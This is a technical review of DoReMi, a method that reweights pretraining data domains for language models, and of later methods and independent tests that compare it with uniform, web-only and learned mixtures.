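Sagawa and colleagues define the loss in group DRO as non-negative, and Xie and colleagues clip the excess loss at zero to meet that condition. They clip each token before averaging, which changes what the score measures. Suppose a domain has two tokens, with excess losses of +1 and −1. The average excess loss is 0, so the proxy does as well as the reference on this domain, but after clipping the tokens count as 1 and 0, and the score is 0.5. A second domain, where the proxy is 0.3 nats behind on every token, scores only 0.3. Each step therefore multiplies the first domain's weight relative to the second's by 1.22, even though the proxy has already caught up on the first and is consistently behind on the second.

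More generally, if the token differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the clipped average is about $0.4s$. Disagreement between two equally good models then looks the same as room to improve. This disagreement is probably larger where text is hard to predict, so clipping may bring back some of the bias towards unpredictable text that excess loss was meant to remove.

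Xie and colleagues acknowledge that clipping departs from the minimax objective but say it is rarely needed in practice. That claim is plausible early in the run, because the untrained proxy is worse than the finished reference on nearly every token, but it is harder to believe for the end of the run. On The Pile, the 280-million-parameter proxy finished with a lower loss on 19 of the 22 domains than a baseline of the same size trained on the same default mixture as the reference. The average excess loss on those domains was therefore probably negative, and any positive score came from clipping.

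Adding a large enough constant to every domain's score would avoid negative scores without clipping. It would leave the updated weights unchanged, since only differences between scores matter. In their adaptation of DoReMi to robot training data, Sima and colleagues leave negative excess losses in the update.

A related method provides some evidence for clipping. *REDUCR* (2023) selects individual training examples using class weights and a separate estimate of irreducible loss for each class. The excess loss of the selected examples fell smoothly throughout training with clipping, but without it fell at first and later became unstable across runs. The suggested explanation is that clipping stops the estimate for one class from counting too heavily against an example. DoReMi uses one reference model for all domains, so it may not gain the same benefit.

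### Results on The Pile

Xie and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models for 200,000 steps each (about 105 billion tokens), one with The Pile's default weights and one with DoReMi's. They tested both models, with one worked example in each prompt, on supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), answering factual questions (NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions), and answering questions about a given text (SQuADv2). DoReMi's weights raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 20.0% to 26.6%, with gains on all five tasks ranging from 2.4 percentage points on WebQuestions to 10.3 on TriviaQA.

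The DoReMi model matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, 2.6 times fewer than the baseline took. In the blog post, Xie and colleagues give the example of a $10 million training run that would cost $3.8 million with DoReMi. That figure leaves out the two small models. Including them, at 8% of the $10 million, brings the total to about $4.6 million, which is lower than the original cost by a factor of about 2.2.

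The new weights differ greatly from the old ones. The table shows nine of the 22 domains, with the raw loss (log-perplexity) of the 8-billion-parameter models in nats per token.

| Domain | Default weight (%) | DoReMi weight (%) | Loss with default weights | Loss with DoReMi weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.66 | 1.36 |
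| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| PhilPapers | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| GitHub | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| StackExchange | 9.3 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| PubMed Central | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| ArXiv | 10.5 | 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.38 |

Most of the added weight went to general web pages. Seven technical and professional sources (the last four in the table plus legal opinions, patents and PubMed abstracts) fell from 51% of the data to 6%. ArXiv alone fell from about 11 billion training tokens to less than 0.4 billion. The five downstream tasks do not test programming, mathematics or specialist scientific knowledge, so they were unlikely to reveal any harm from this shift.

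DoReMi also lowered the loss on all 22 domains. The highest domain loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46, but this mostly reflects a general improvement, since the average loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40. The gap between the worst domain and the average narrowed only slightly, from 0.07 to 0.06 nats.

How much a domain improved also had little to do with how its weight changed. The loss on ArXiv fell by 0.26 nats even though its share of the data shrank by a factor of 29, while the loss on Pile-CC fell by 0.23 nats with more than five times as much data. The 13 domains that lost weight and the nine that gained weight both improved by 0.24 nats on average. If extra data were the main reason for a domain's improvement, the domains that gained weight should have improved more.

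The losses are also oddly similar. With the default weights, they all lie between 1.58 and 1.71, even though The Pile includes source code, chat logs, parliamentary records and novels. For Sheared LLaMA, by contrast, the predicted loss on web text was nearly three times that on GitHub. A different tokenizer would change these figures, but it probably would not make code and web pages equally hard to predict. The similarity makes the losses for single domains difficult to interpret.

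### Why every domain might improve

Xie and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a model can improve on a domain even when most of that domain's data is removed from the mixture. Very predictable text takes few examples to learn. For very unpredictable text, the best prediction is close to uniform over tokens, which is roughly what a newly initialized model already produces. The mixture can therefore include less of both kinds with little harm to performance, and more text of medium difficulty. What the model learns from that text may carry over to the other domains.

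They support the first part of the argument with a small example. Three domains each produce tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the learner estimates the token probabilities of each domain separately. It begins with a uniform guess, which counts as much as one observed token. After $n$ samples from a domain, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\frac{n H + \Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H$ measures how unpredictable the domain is and $\Delta$ is the squared distance between the uniform guess and the truth. In a simulation with 500 samples, DoReMi returned weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0. The errors in the table follow from the formula.

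| Token probabilities | Error with equal shares | DoReMi weight | Error with DoReMi weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.000024 | 0.39 | 0.000017 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.61 | 0.0015 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.0040 | 0 | 0 |

The error falls in all three domains, so reweighting does not always involve a trade-off. But the example depends on the random domain, where the initial guess is exactly right and any data can only make it worse. Real text is far from random. A uniform guess over 256,000 tokens has a loss of 12.5 nats, while the 8-billion-parameter baseline's loss is at most 1.71 on any domain of The Pile. The domains that lost the most weight, such as ArXiv and PubMed Central, are neither the easiest nor the hardest by reported loss. Learning that carries over from web pages to other text would have to account for most of the improvement, and the example leaves it out.

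### Iterated DoReMi on the GLaM data

The weights depend on the reference model, which depends on the initial mixture. Iterated DoReMi uses the weights from one round as the initial mixture of the next and stops when no domain weight changes by more than 0.001. Xie and colleagues tested it on the data of Google's GLaM model, starting from equal weights. GLaM's developers had chosen their weights partly by how well small models trained on each source performed on downstream tasks.

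The paper says this dataset has eight domains, which appears to be a mistake. Its table of weights lists six, and in every column those six weights sum to 1 apart from rounding, which leaves no weight for two more domains. *GLaM* (2021) also lists six.

| Domain | GLaM's own weights | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Conversations | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
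| Books | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Wikipedia | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Forums | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| News | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the first-round weights was about as accurate as one trained with uniform sampling. With the second-round weights, it was about as accurate as a model trained with GLaM's own weights. This is the best evidence that DoReMi can find a good mixture without information about downstream tasks, since GLaM's developers chose their weights using some of the tasks in the evaluation. But they also took the size of each source into account, so their weights are a strong comparison but not necessarily the best possible mixture.

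On GLaM's data, the first round of DoReMi brought no clear gain over the baseline of uniform sampling. On The Pile, Xie and colleagues compared one round of DoReMi only with the default weights. The 6.5-point improvement there could therefore come partly from weaknesses in the default mixture that a simpler change would also fix.

Converged weights reproduce themselves when they are used to train the reference model, but they are not necessarily optimal. When Xie and colleagues trained main models with 280 million parameters, the second-round weights gave slightly lower accuracy than the first-round weights, although they worked better at 8 billion. Each further round also requires training two more small models. A round takes 8% of the main run's compute, so two rounds take about 16%, and a third to confirm convergence brings the total to about 24%.

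### Proxies that fail at their own objective

If DoReMi works because the proxy is robust, the proxy itself should do well even on its worst domain. Xie and colleagues checked this on The Pile by training proxies and main models of the same size. The table shows each model's highest raw loss on any domain and how many of the 22 domains it beats the baseline on.

| Size | Baseline: worst loss | Main model: worst loss | Main model: domains better | Proxy: worst loss | Proxy: domains better |
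|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280M | 2.39 | 2.19 | 22 | 2.33 | 19 |
| 510M | 2.14 | 2.14 | 15 | 2.23 | 0 |
| 760M | 2.05 | 2.00 | 17 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 1B | 1.94 | 1.92 | 19 | 2.11 | 0 |

The proxy was worse than the baseline on every domain at 510 million parameters and above. These proxies had both a higher average loss and a higher worst-case loss, so they were not sacrificing average performance for a better worst case, as a robust model may. The difficulty of the objective cannot explain the failure either. A proxy with the same parameter values as the reference model would have zero excess loss on every domain, so the lowest achievable worst-case excess loss is zero or less. The one-billion-parameter proxy ended about 0.15 nats above the baseline on average. Group DRO had not come close to solving its minimax problem, and no theory suggests that the domain weights averaged over such a run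 should be good.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the proxy uses its weights. The main model is trained on more examples from domains with higher weights, whereas the proxy is trained on the same number from every domain, with each domain's loss multiplied by its weight. Averaged over the run with 280 million parameters, Pile-CC had 61% of the weight but only one in 22 of the sequences, so each of its tokens counted about 13 times as much as it would have under equal weights. The proxy was trained on fewer than 5 billion tokens of Pile-CC, while a main model with those weights would be trained on about 63 billion in the same number of steps. The proxy's gradients are also noisier. If noise is similar across domains, a minibatch of 512 sequences with these weights is only as informative as about 60 equally weighted sequences.

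This explains why a proxy can be worse than the main model, but not why the problem grows with size. Xie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a version of group DRO that resamples the data instead of rescaling the loss.

Although the one-billion-parameter proxy was poor, a main model of the same size trained with its domain weights reached the baseline's accuracy more than twice as fast. Across the four sizes, DoReMi raised average downstream accuracy by about 2 points and matched the baseline in a quarter of the steps. The effect on loss was much less consistent. Average loss over domains fell by 0.19 nats at 280 million parameters, by only 0.02 to 0.04 at the three larger sizes, and by 0.24 in the main experiment at 8 billion.

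### Different proxies, different mixtures

The size of the proxy also changes the weights. The 280-million-parameter proxy gave 61% to Pile-CC and 10% to OpenWebText2, while the one-billion-parameter proxy gave them 12% and 33%. Xie and colleagues describe the pattern over the remaining domains as similar, and both proxies did considerably reduce the shares of PubMed Central, GitHub and legal text. But the smaller proxy cut the share of PubMed abstracts to 1.1%, while the larger one greatly increased it, to 14.6%.

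Turning the weights from one DoReMi run into those from the other would mean moving 57% of the training data to different domains. That is about as much as the 58% needed to turn The Pile's default weights, which DoReMi was supposed to improve, into the smaller proxy's. Xie and colleagues suggest that there may be several local minima among the possible weights. If so, DoReMi finds one of several useful mixtures, and a single domain's weight is weak evidence of how much a large model needs that domain.

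Nor did larger proxies consistently produce better weights for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the weights | Worst-domain loss | Average accuracy on five tasks (%) | Accuracy on SQuADv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 1.71 | 20.03 | 44.43 |
| 70M proxy | 1.63 | 21.11 | 40.99 |
| 150M proxy | 1.56 | 22.51 | 46.53 |
| 280M proxy | 1.46 | 26.56 | 51.89 |
| 1B proxy | 1.58 | 22.35 | 42.22 |

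All four proxies lowered the loss on every domain, so some of the benefit does not depend on the exact proxy size. But only one size produced the 6.5-point gain, while the others gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points. With the smallest and largest proxies, accuracy on SQuADv2 fell below the baseline. Xie and colleagues recommend a proxy with 280 million parameters. Someone with a different dataset or a larger main model cannot tell in advance whether that size is still best, and training several main models to find out would take far more compute than the method saves.

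A larger share of general web text could explain these results more simply. Pile-CC and OpenWebText2 make up 24% of the Pile's default mixture, 71% of the mixture from the smaller proxy, and 45% of the mixture from the larger one. If more web text makes a model better at most tasks, both mixtures would help even though they differ in detail and came from proxies of very different quality. Testing this requires comparing them with simple mixtures, as other researchers later did.

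### Only the hardest or only the easiest domains

Xie and colleagues also tested whether DoReMi needs both parts of the excess loss. One variant based the weights on the proxy's loss alone, which favours the domains hardest for the proxy. The other used only the negative loss of the reference model, which favours the domains easiest for the reference. All models in this test had 280 million parameters.

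| Weights follow | Worst-domain loss | Average loss | Domains better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights (baseline) | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| Excess loss (DoReMi) | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 |
| Hardest domains | 2.66 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Easiest domains | 4.27 | 4.18 | 0 |

Training for the hardest domain raised the worst-domain loss by 0.27 nats. This agrees with the results of Oren and colleagues and is the paper's clearest support for subtracting a reference loss.

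The other variant is a weak comparison. The reference model does not change during the run, so the domain where its loss is lowest gains weight at almost every step. A 0.01-nat lead in loss becomes a weight ratio of about 22,000 after 1,000 steps, and nearly all of the weight probably ends up on one domain. A model trained on one domain will do badly on the other 21. The ablation shows that excess loss works much better than either of its parts alone, but it does not show whether adaptive weights are better than a sensible fixed mixture.

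### Training budgets and the choice of domains

The averaged weights also depend on how long the proxy trains. Suppose a domain has a weight of 0.6 for the first 50,000 steps and 0.01 afterwards. Its average weight is 0.6 in a run of 50,000 steps, 0.16 in a run of 200,000 and 0.05 in a run of 800,000. Xie and colleagues warn that a smaller compute budget may therefore require very different weights. They ran the proxy for as many steps as the main model, which avoids the problem but takes a lot of compute. Since the weights changed little after 50,000 steps, they suggest stopping earlier and extrapolating, though they did not try it. They also leave open why weights from a small model help a model 30 times larger, and how far this transfer extends.

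The domains in DoReMi are sources of text, so the algorithm can change the share of Pile-CC but not the balance of topics within it. Xie and colleagues expect finer domains to bring larger gains, and note that DoReMi had a bigger effect on The Pile than on the GLaM data, which has fewer domains. But with very fine domains, there is again a risk that all the weight moves to a few bad examples. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) selects a subset of the individual examples in each minibatch, and interprets the resulting mixture of domains as an approximation to DoReMi's weights.

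The choice of domains also limits what DoReMi can do for minorities. DoReMi only reweights whole domains, so a dialect that makes up 1% of Pile-CC will still make up 1% of it, whatever weight the domain gets. Xie and colleagues suggest that such methods can narrow the gap between majority and minority subgroups, because a large group cannot outweigh a small one in a worst-case loss. Their experiments measure performance on text sources and general questions, and do not test this for any group of people.

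## Independent tests of DoReMi against simpler mixtures

Other researchers have found DoReMi less reliable than its original results suggested. In reruns on a second corpus, it performed worse than uniform sampling about as often as it performed better. Its published weights for The Pile improve on the default mixture, but training on web pages alone does equally well on the same benchmarks.

These tests mostly measure average perplexity or benchmark accuracy, and the rival methods mostly minimize average loss. DoReMi minimizes the largest excess loss, so it could lose some comparisons even if it worked as intended.

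### Six mixtures from SlimPajama

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) reran DoReMi on SlimPajama, a public corpus with seven domains: ArXiv, books, GitHub, StackExchange, Wikipedia and two collections of web pages, CommonCrawl and C4. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of these domains. The runs were short. They used about 80 million tokens for two or three domains and 655 million for all seven, whereas Xie and colleagues had used 105 billion.

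The baseline was uniform sampling, which needs no extra training runs. The table shows the baseline's test perplexity, averaged over the domains in each mixture, and how much DoReMi and Aioli, Chen and colleagues' own method, changed it. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Domains in the mixture | Uniform sampling | DoReMi | Aioli | DoReMi's weight for GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | – |
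| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | – |
| ArXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | – |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 | 86% |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 | 71% |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 | 47% |

DoReMi lost only on the three mixtures that include GitHub, and it gave GitHub by far the largest weight in each. For GitHub and C4, a search over ten fixed mixtures selected 30% GitHub, which did better than uniform sampling. On The Pile, by contrast, DoReMi had reduced GitHub's share.

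The short runs may explain the difference. As on The Pile, the proxy probably gives more weight to text with a low reference loss in its first steps, and code is usually the most predictable text. Suppose the reference loss on GitHub is 1.4 nats lower than on C4, as in the targets for Sheared LLaMA. Even with the step size of 0.01 that Chen and colleagues used, a hundredth of the original, about 130 steps at that gap would move the weights from equal shares to 86% GitHub and 14% C4. Once the gaps have shrunk to 0.1 nats, changing the ratio by a factor of 2.7 takes about 1,000 steps, so a run of 5,000 steps may end before GitHub's weight falls back. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it is right, DoReMi might do better with longer runs or a different step size.

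The metric also disadvantages mixtures with a lot of code. Increasing the loss by 0.1 nats adds about 5.3 points to a perplexity of 50 but only 0.5 to a perplexity of 5. The average therefore depends mainly on domains that are hard to predict, and improving on an easy one, such as code, lowers it only slightly.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with less compute for choosing the weights. Each method had a budget of half a training run, whereas DoReMi had previously used two full runs. With the smaller budget, DoReMi won and lost on the same mixtures as before, and it was 2.3 points worse than uniform sampling on all seven domains.

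No earlier method in the study beat uniform sampling on all six mixtures. Aioli did, by an average of 0.27 points, but its weights for the full corpus, averaged over training, were between 14.0% and 14.4% for every domain, close to the 14.3% that uniform sampling gives each one.

The ranking changed on downstream tasks. After training on all seven domains, the DoReMi model averaged 32.4% on eight tasks, compared with 30.5% for uniform sampling and 31.1% for Aioli. About three quarters of DoReMi's advantage over uniform sampling came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which DoReMi scored 51% and uniform sampling 39%. Random guessing would score 50%, so this is weak evidence of a better model. On the other seven tasks, DoReMi led by about 0.6 points. Across all the methods, lower perplexity went with slightly worse downstream accuracy, so neither measure can substitute for the other at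 this scale.

### Effects between domains

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to an assumption that DoReMi makes about how domains affect each other. They describe several mixing methods with one equation for a short stretch of training:

$$L_i^{\text{new}} = L_i - \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j .$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of domain $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is how much training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$. To reduce the total loss, a method should favour the domain with the largest column sum, $\sum_i A_{ij}$, which counts its effect on all domains. DoReMi's update corresponds to a diagonal matrix, as if training on a domain improved only that domain.

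This can reverse the choice. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 60% GitHub and 40% C4 for 2,000 steps, then tried different mixtures for the next 100 steps and fitted the matrix to the changes in loss. With GitHub first and C4 second, they obtained

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.119 & 0.027 \\ -0.010 & 0.104 \end{pmatrix}.$$

More C4 also helped with GitHub, while more GitHub slightly hurt C4. The column sums are 0.109 for GitHub and 0.131 for C4, so C4 deserves more weight. Refitting the matrix with the off-diagonal entries forced to zero gave diagonal entries of 0.135 for GitHub and 0.098 for C4, which favours GitHub.

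Aioli estimates the full matrix during the main run, which it divides into 20 rounds. At the start of each round, it trains briefly on a series of mixtures that each favour a different domain, and records how every domain's validation loss changes. It then solves a set of linear equations for the matrix and updates the domain weights multiplicatively, favouring domains with larger column sums. The method needs no reference or proxy model, but it needs frequent evaluations.

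The missing cross-domain effects cannot fully explain why DoReMi loses to simpler mixtures. Chen and colleagues also ran a version of Aioli with a diagonal matrix, and it still beat uniform sampling on all six mixtures, by 0.23 points on average. That version fitted the diagonal to measured changes in loss, whereas DoReMi fills it with excess losses, and a large excess loss doesn't guarantee that more data will reduce it quickly.

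### Gradient alignment

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, also objected to DoReMi's objective. They argued that matching a reference model on every domain is a different aim from lowering the average loss, and that it makes the result depend on how good the reference model is. Their method trains one proxy model and no reference. At every step it scores domain $j$ by

$$W_j = \nabla L_j \cdot \sum_i \nabla L_i ,$$

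the inner product of that domain's gradient with the sum of all the domains' gradients. To a first approximation, a small training step on domain $j$ lowers the total loss in proportion to this score. The weights then rise multiplicatively with the scores, and the main model uses their average over the proxy run, as in DoReMi.

A domain can score well because it helps others or because its own gradient is large. In an invented example, the gradients for code, web pages and chat logs are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which sum to (3, 2). The dot product of each gradient with this sum gives scores of 6 for code, 5 for web pages and 2 for chat logs. Code gets 4 of its 6 points from its own gradient, while web pages get 3 of their 5 from the other two domains. Developers who care about one domain in particular can replace the sum with that domain's gradient.

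Fan and colleagues reran DoReMi on all seven domains of SlimPajama with reference and proxy models of 82 million parameters, then trained main models with up to 684 million parameters. At the largest size, a DoReMi mixture from 10,000-step runs gave slightly lower accuracy than uniform sampling on six reasoning tasks. With 50,000-step runs, DoReMi beat uniform sampling on most tasks. DoGE, using 10,000 steps, beat the longer DoReMi runs on five of the six tasks and outperformed uniform sampling by an average of 1.7 points. It also had the lowest average perplexity, which it is designed to minimize.

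The two DoReMi runs produced different mixtures. Their weights differed by an average of 0.08 per domain, so turning one mixture into the other would mean moving 28% of the training data between domains. The weights also fluctuated widely from step to step in both runs. Even the longer run covered only about 3.3 billion tokens, 3% of what Xie and colleagues used for their proxies, so these results are better evidence about DoReMi on a small training budget than about the full procedure.

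DoGE also did worse when others tested it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it beat uniform sampling on only one of the six mixtures, and it still lost on two of them with models of 1.4 billion parameters. It worked much better with a specific target. When the researchers trained on ArXiv, books and GitHub and tested on StackExchange, DoGE lowered perplexity by 7.6 points from uniform sampling's 39.6, more than any other method. Both DoReMi and DoGE have done best in their developers' experiments, probably in part because short runs are sensitive to settings such as the step size.

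A more recent comparison on SlimPajama adds little independent evidence. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, list average accuracies of 36.5% for DoReMi and 35.4% for uniform sampling, using a GPT-2-type model. But their scores for uniform sampling, DoReMi and DoGE are identical to those of Chen and colleagues on five of the six tasks the two papers share, although the models are supposed to be different. Their validation perplexities, 3.30 for DoReMi and 3.31 for DoGE, are implausibly low for such small models and equal the natural logarithms of the perplexities in *Aioli*, 27.1 and 27.4. The scores may therefore not come from new training runs.

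### Published weights and a web-only mixture

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared mixtures on The Pile without rerunning DoReMi. Liu and colleagues took the published domain weights from DoReMi's 280-million-parameter proxy, dropped five domains that were no longer available for copyright reasons, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. This raised Pile-CC's share from 61% to 74%. Their tokenizer also had about 50,000 tokens, while Xie and colleagues' had 256,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the weights may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage, and that transferring weights between tokenizers is a problem for all such methods.

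Their own method treats the choice of mixture as a regression problem. They drew 512 random mixtures, trained a model with only one million parameters on each, and measured its validation loss on Pile-CC. They then fitted boosted decision trees to predict this loss from the domain weights. Predictions take so little compute that they could search a huge number of other mixtures, and they averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The method relies on rank invariance, the assumption that mixtures keep the same order of quality when the model and the dataset grow. In a check on 64 models with one billion parameters each, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97.

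RegMix optimizes the loss on one domain that the developer chooses. Liu and colleagues chose Pile-CC because, across those 64 models, the loss on it tracked benchmark accuracy more closely than the loss on any other domain, including Wikipedia. They also trained a model on Pile-CC alone, an obvious comparison that Xie and colleagues had left out. The models in the table have one billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens. The last column averages five runs of a second evaluation, which had no worked examples in the prompt.

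| Mixture | Share of Pile-CC (%) | Average accuracy, 14 tasks (%) | Average accuracy, second evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 14 | 45.1 | 39.5 |
| Online Data Mixing | 9 | 45.0 | – |
| DoReMi | 74 | 46.8 | 41.1 |
| RegMix | 87 | 47.3 | 41.5 |
| Pile-CC only | 100 | 46.8 | 41.2 |

DoReMi's weights improved on the default mixture in both evaluations, so this part of the original result holds with a different tokenizer and model. But the web-only model did as well as DoReMi's, and its mixture took no compute to design. RegMix did slightly better than both, and finding its weights took about a tenth of the compute DoReMi used.

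Online Data Mixing, which Albalak and colleagues proposed in 2023, adjusts the weights while the main model trains. It treats the choice of domain as a multi-armed bandit problem and uses the model's loss on a domain as the reward, so it tends to favour domains with high raw loss. Liu and colleagues used its final weights as a fixed mixture instead of adjusting them during training. Those weights are fairly even, from 1.6% for GitHub to 8.9% for Pile-CC, and they gave no improvement over the default. An even spread over The Pile's domains therefore seems no better than the default on these benchmarks. The three better mixtures all have a very large share of web text.

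The benchmarks mostly test reading comprehension, common sense and elementary science. None tests programming, and models at this scale score close to chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A model trained only on Pile-CC would presumably be poor at code and specialist text, but these results would not show it.

### Mixing laws

A mixing law is a formula that predicts the loss on each domain from the domain weights. In the version that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024, the loss on domain $i$ is

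$$L_i(p) = c_i + b_i \exp\Big(-\sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j\Big).$$

Developers train several small models on different mixtures, fit the formula's constants to the results, and choose the weights with the lowest predicted loss. When the predicted loss is averaged over the domains, this is again an average-loss objective. Unlike boosted trees, the formula assumes a particular relationship between weights and loss, so it needs fewer training runs, but its predictions can be misleading if that assumption is wrong.

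The formula's shape appears to be right for small models. Chen and colleagues found that it explained 99% of the variation in loss on their six mixtures. Its constants were difficult to estimate, because seven domains require nine constants each and they had ten training runs. The resulting mixture left out books, C4 and GitHub and was 1.6 perplexity points worse than uniform sampling. When the ten runs had only 2,000 steps each instead of 40,000, the mixture was 11 points worse. Yet the mixture from the full-length runs gave the highest downstream accuracy of any method in the study, 33.3%, perhaps because the tasks depended little on the missing domains.

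Liu and colleagues doubt that such laws capture how domains interact. They plotted each domain's loss against its own weight and found a clear pattern for mathematics but not for most other domains, including Pile-CC. This is a weak objection to the formula above, which uses all the weights at once and so would also produce a scattered plot against a single weight.

A more serious concern is that results from short runs may not hold for long ones. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the ranking of domains at a small data scale reversed with ten times as much data. Power-law curves fitted at the small scale also failed to predict the losses at the larger one. This affects both regression and mixing laws, because they save compute by learning from small runs. It is also a risk for DoReMi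 when the proxy trains for much less time than the main model.

### What accounts for DoReMi's gains

DoReMi's advantage over The Pile's default weights could come from its worst-case objective, its reference model, or a poor default mixture. The evidence best supports the last explanation. A web-only mixture matches DoReMi's benchmark accuracy without any optimization. DoReMi does not reliably beat uniform sampling on SlimPajama, and its first round on the GLaM data did not clearly do so either.

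A poor default does not fully explain Xie and colleagues' results. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a lower loss on all 22 domains, including code and scientific papers, which a model trained only on web text probably could not achieve. Liu and colleagues compared the methods' losses only on Pile-CC, so they did not test this result.

The reference model clearly matters within DoReMi, since weighting by raw loss made the small models worse on every domain. But GitHub still made up 86% of a two-domain mixture when the reference loss was subtracted. Subtracting it seems to prevent the serious error of giving too much weight to unpredictable text, but may encourage giving too much weight to predictable text early in training.

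There is little evidence for the worst-case objective itself. None of the comparisons above measures the largest excess loss, so they do not show whether DoReMi protects the worst domain better than the alternatives. In the original experiments, the larger proxy models failed to optimize the worst-case objective but still produced useful domain weights, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on solving the worst-case problem.

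These last two explanations are hard to separate by experiment. The reference model matters only because the objective compares domains. If DoReMi minimized the average excess loss instead of the largest, the reference losses would sum to a constant and not affect the optimal weights. A useful test would be to train models on The Pile with DoReMi's weights, uniform sampling, a mixture tuned for average loss, and a simple web-heavy mixture, and report each model's loss on every domain.

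### Choosing mixtures in 2026

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to domain size as strong baselines that are often the first choice when resources are tight. It says learned mixtures can outperform them, but need more resources and often transfer poorly to other data, models or objectives. The lack of standard benchmarks also makes the methods hard to compare.

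Temperature sampling lies between the two basic rules. If domain $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the data, its weight is proportional to $s_i^{1/T}$. A temperature $T$ of 1 keeps the original proportions, and a very high temperature approaches uniform sampling. With $T = 3.33$, shares of 90% and 10% become 66% and 34%. The survey lists eight multilingual models that use this rule, with temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33. One of them, mmBERT, raises the temperature in stages during training.

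Giving small domains more weight means repeating their text. Uniform sampling would raise PhilPapers from 0.3% of The Pile to 4.5%, and in a long training run the model would see the same papers many times. Another rule, UniMax, therefore samples as evenly as possible but limits how many times any domain's text is repeated. DoReMi's objective has no such limit, although its weights may also require more text than a small domain contains.

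It is unclear whether any large model from 2025 or 2026 sets its data mixture with a worst-case objective. In a documented case from 2023, the developers of Sheared LLaMA used group DRO weight updates in the main training run, but they did so to repair uneven damage from pruning. The eight models in the survey's list protect small languages with a formula based only on how much text each language has, so a language gets no extra weight for being harder to learn.

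Newer research methods mostly try to learn weights with less compute and make them more stable. Yuan and colleagues show that DoReMi's weights oscillate strongly throughout a run and argue that it needs a large part of the corpus before their average settles. Their method, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights. A small network sets the distribution's parameters based on the current loss on each domain. ByDoRe draws a mixture from the distribution, trains the proxy on it for one step, and adjusts the network in the direction that should improve the loss on a validation set. A penalty keeps the distribution from narrowing too quickly.

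Yuan and colleagues report that ByDoRe matches RegMix's average accuracy on The Pile with 0.8% of the training compute. If others confirm this, compute will no longer be a strong objection to learning mixtures directly. But ByDoRe uses neither DoReMi's reference model nor its worst-case objective. It favours the mixture that works best on the validation set, so a domain that contributes little to that set has little influence on the weights, even if the model performs poorly on it.

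## MixMax and GRAPE: later methods for worst-case data mixing

Most successors to DoReMi dropped its worst-case objective, but MixMax and GRAPE kept it. MixMax searches directly for the hardest mixture of the training domains. This avoids the game between domain weights and model, which DoReMi failed to solve with larger proxy models. GRAPE takes the worst case over the tasks that model developers care about instead of over the training domains. MixMax has the stronger theory, but its assumptions exclude most of the reasons mixtures matter in pretraining. GRAPE improved worst-case performance in its developers' experiments, though only with small models.

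### Why the right weights may not be enough

With a convex loss, as Sagawa and colleagues proved, a robust model is also optimal for ordinary training on some fixed mixture. The reason is that the order of the two players in group DRO then does not matter:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \max_q \min_\theta \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is a search for the hardest mixture, on which even the best model has a high loss.

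With neural networks, the right-hand side can be smaller than the left. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, proved a weaker result that does not need convexity. At every local minimum of the worst-case problem, the gradient of the loss on some mixture of the groups is zero. But that point may be a maximum or a saddle point of the mixture loss, and ordinary training moves away from those.

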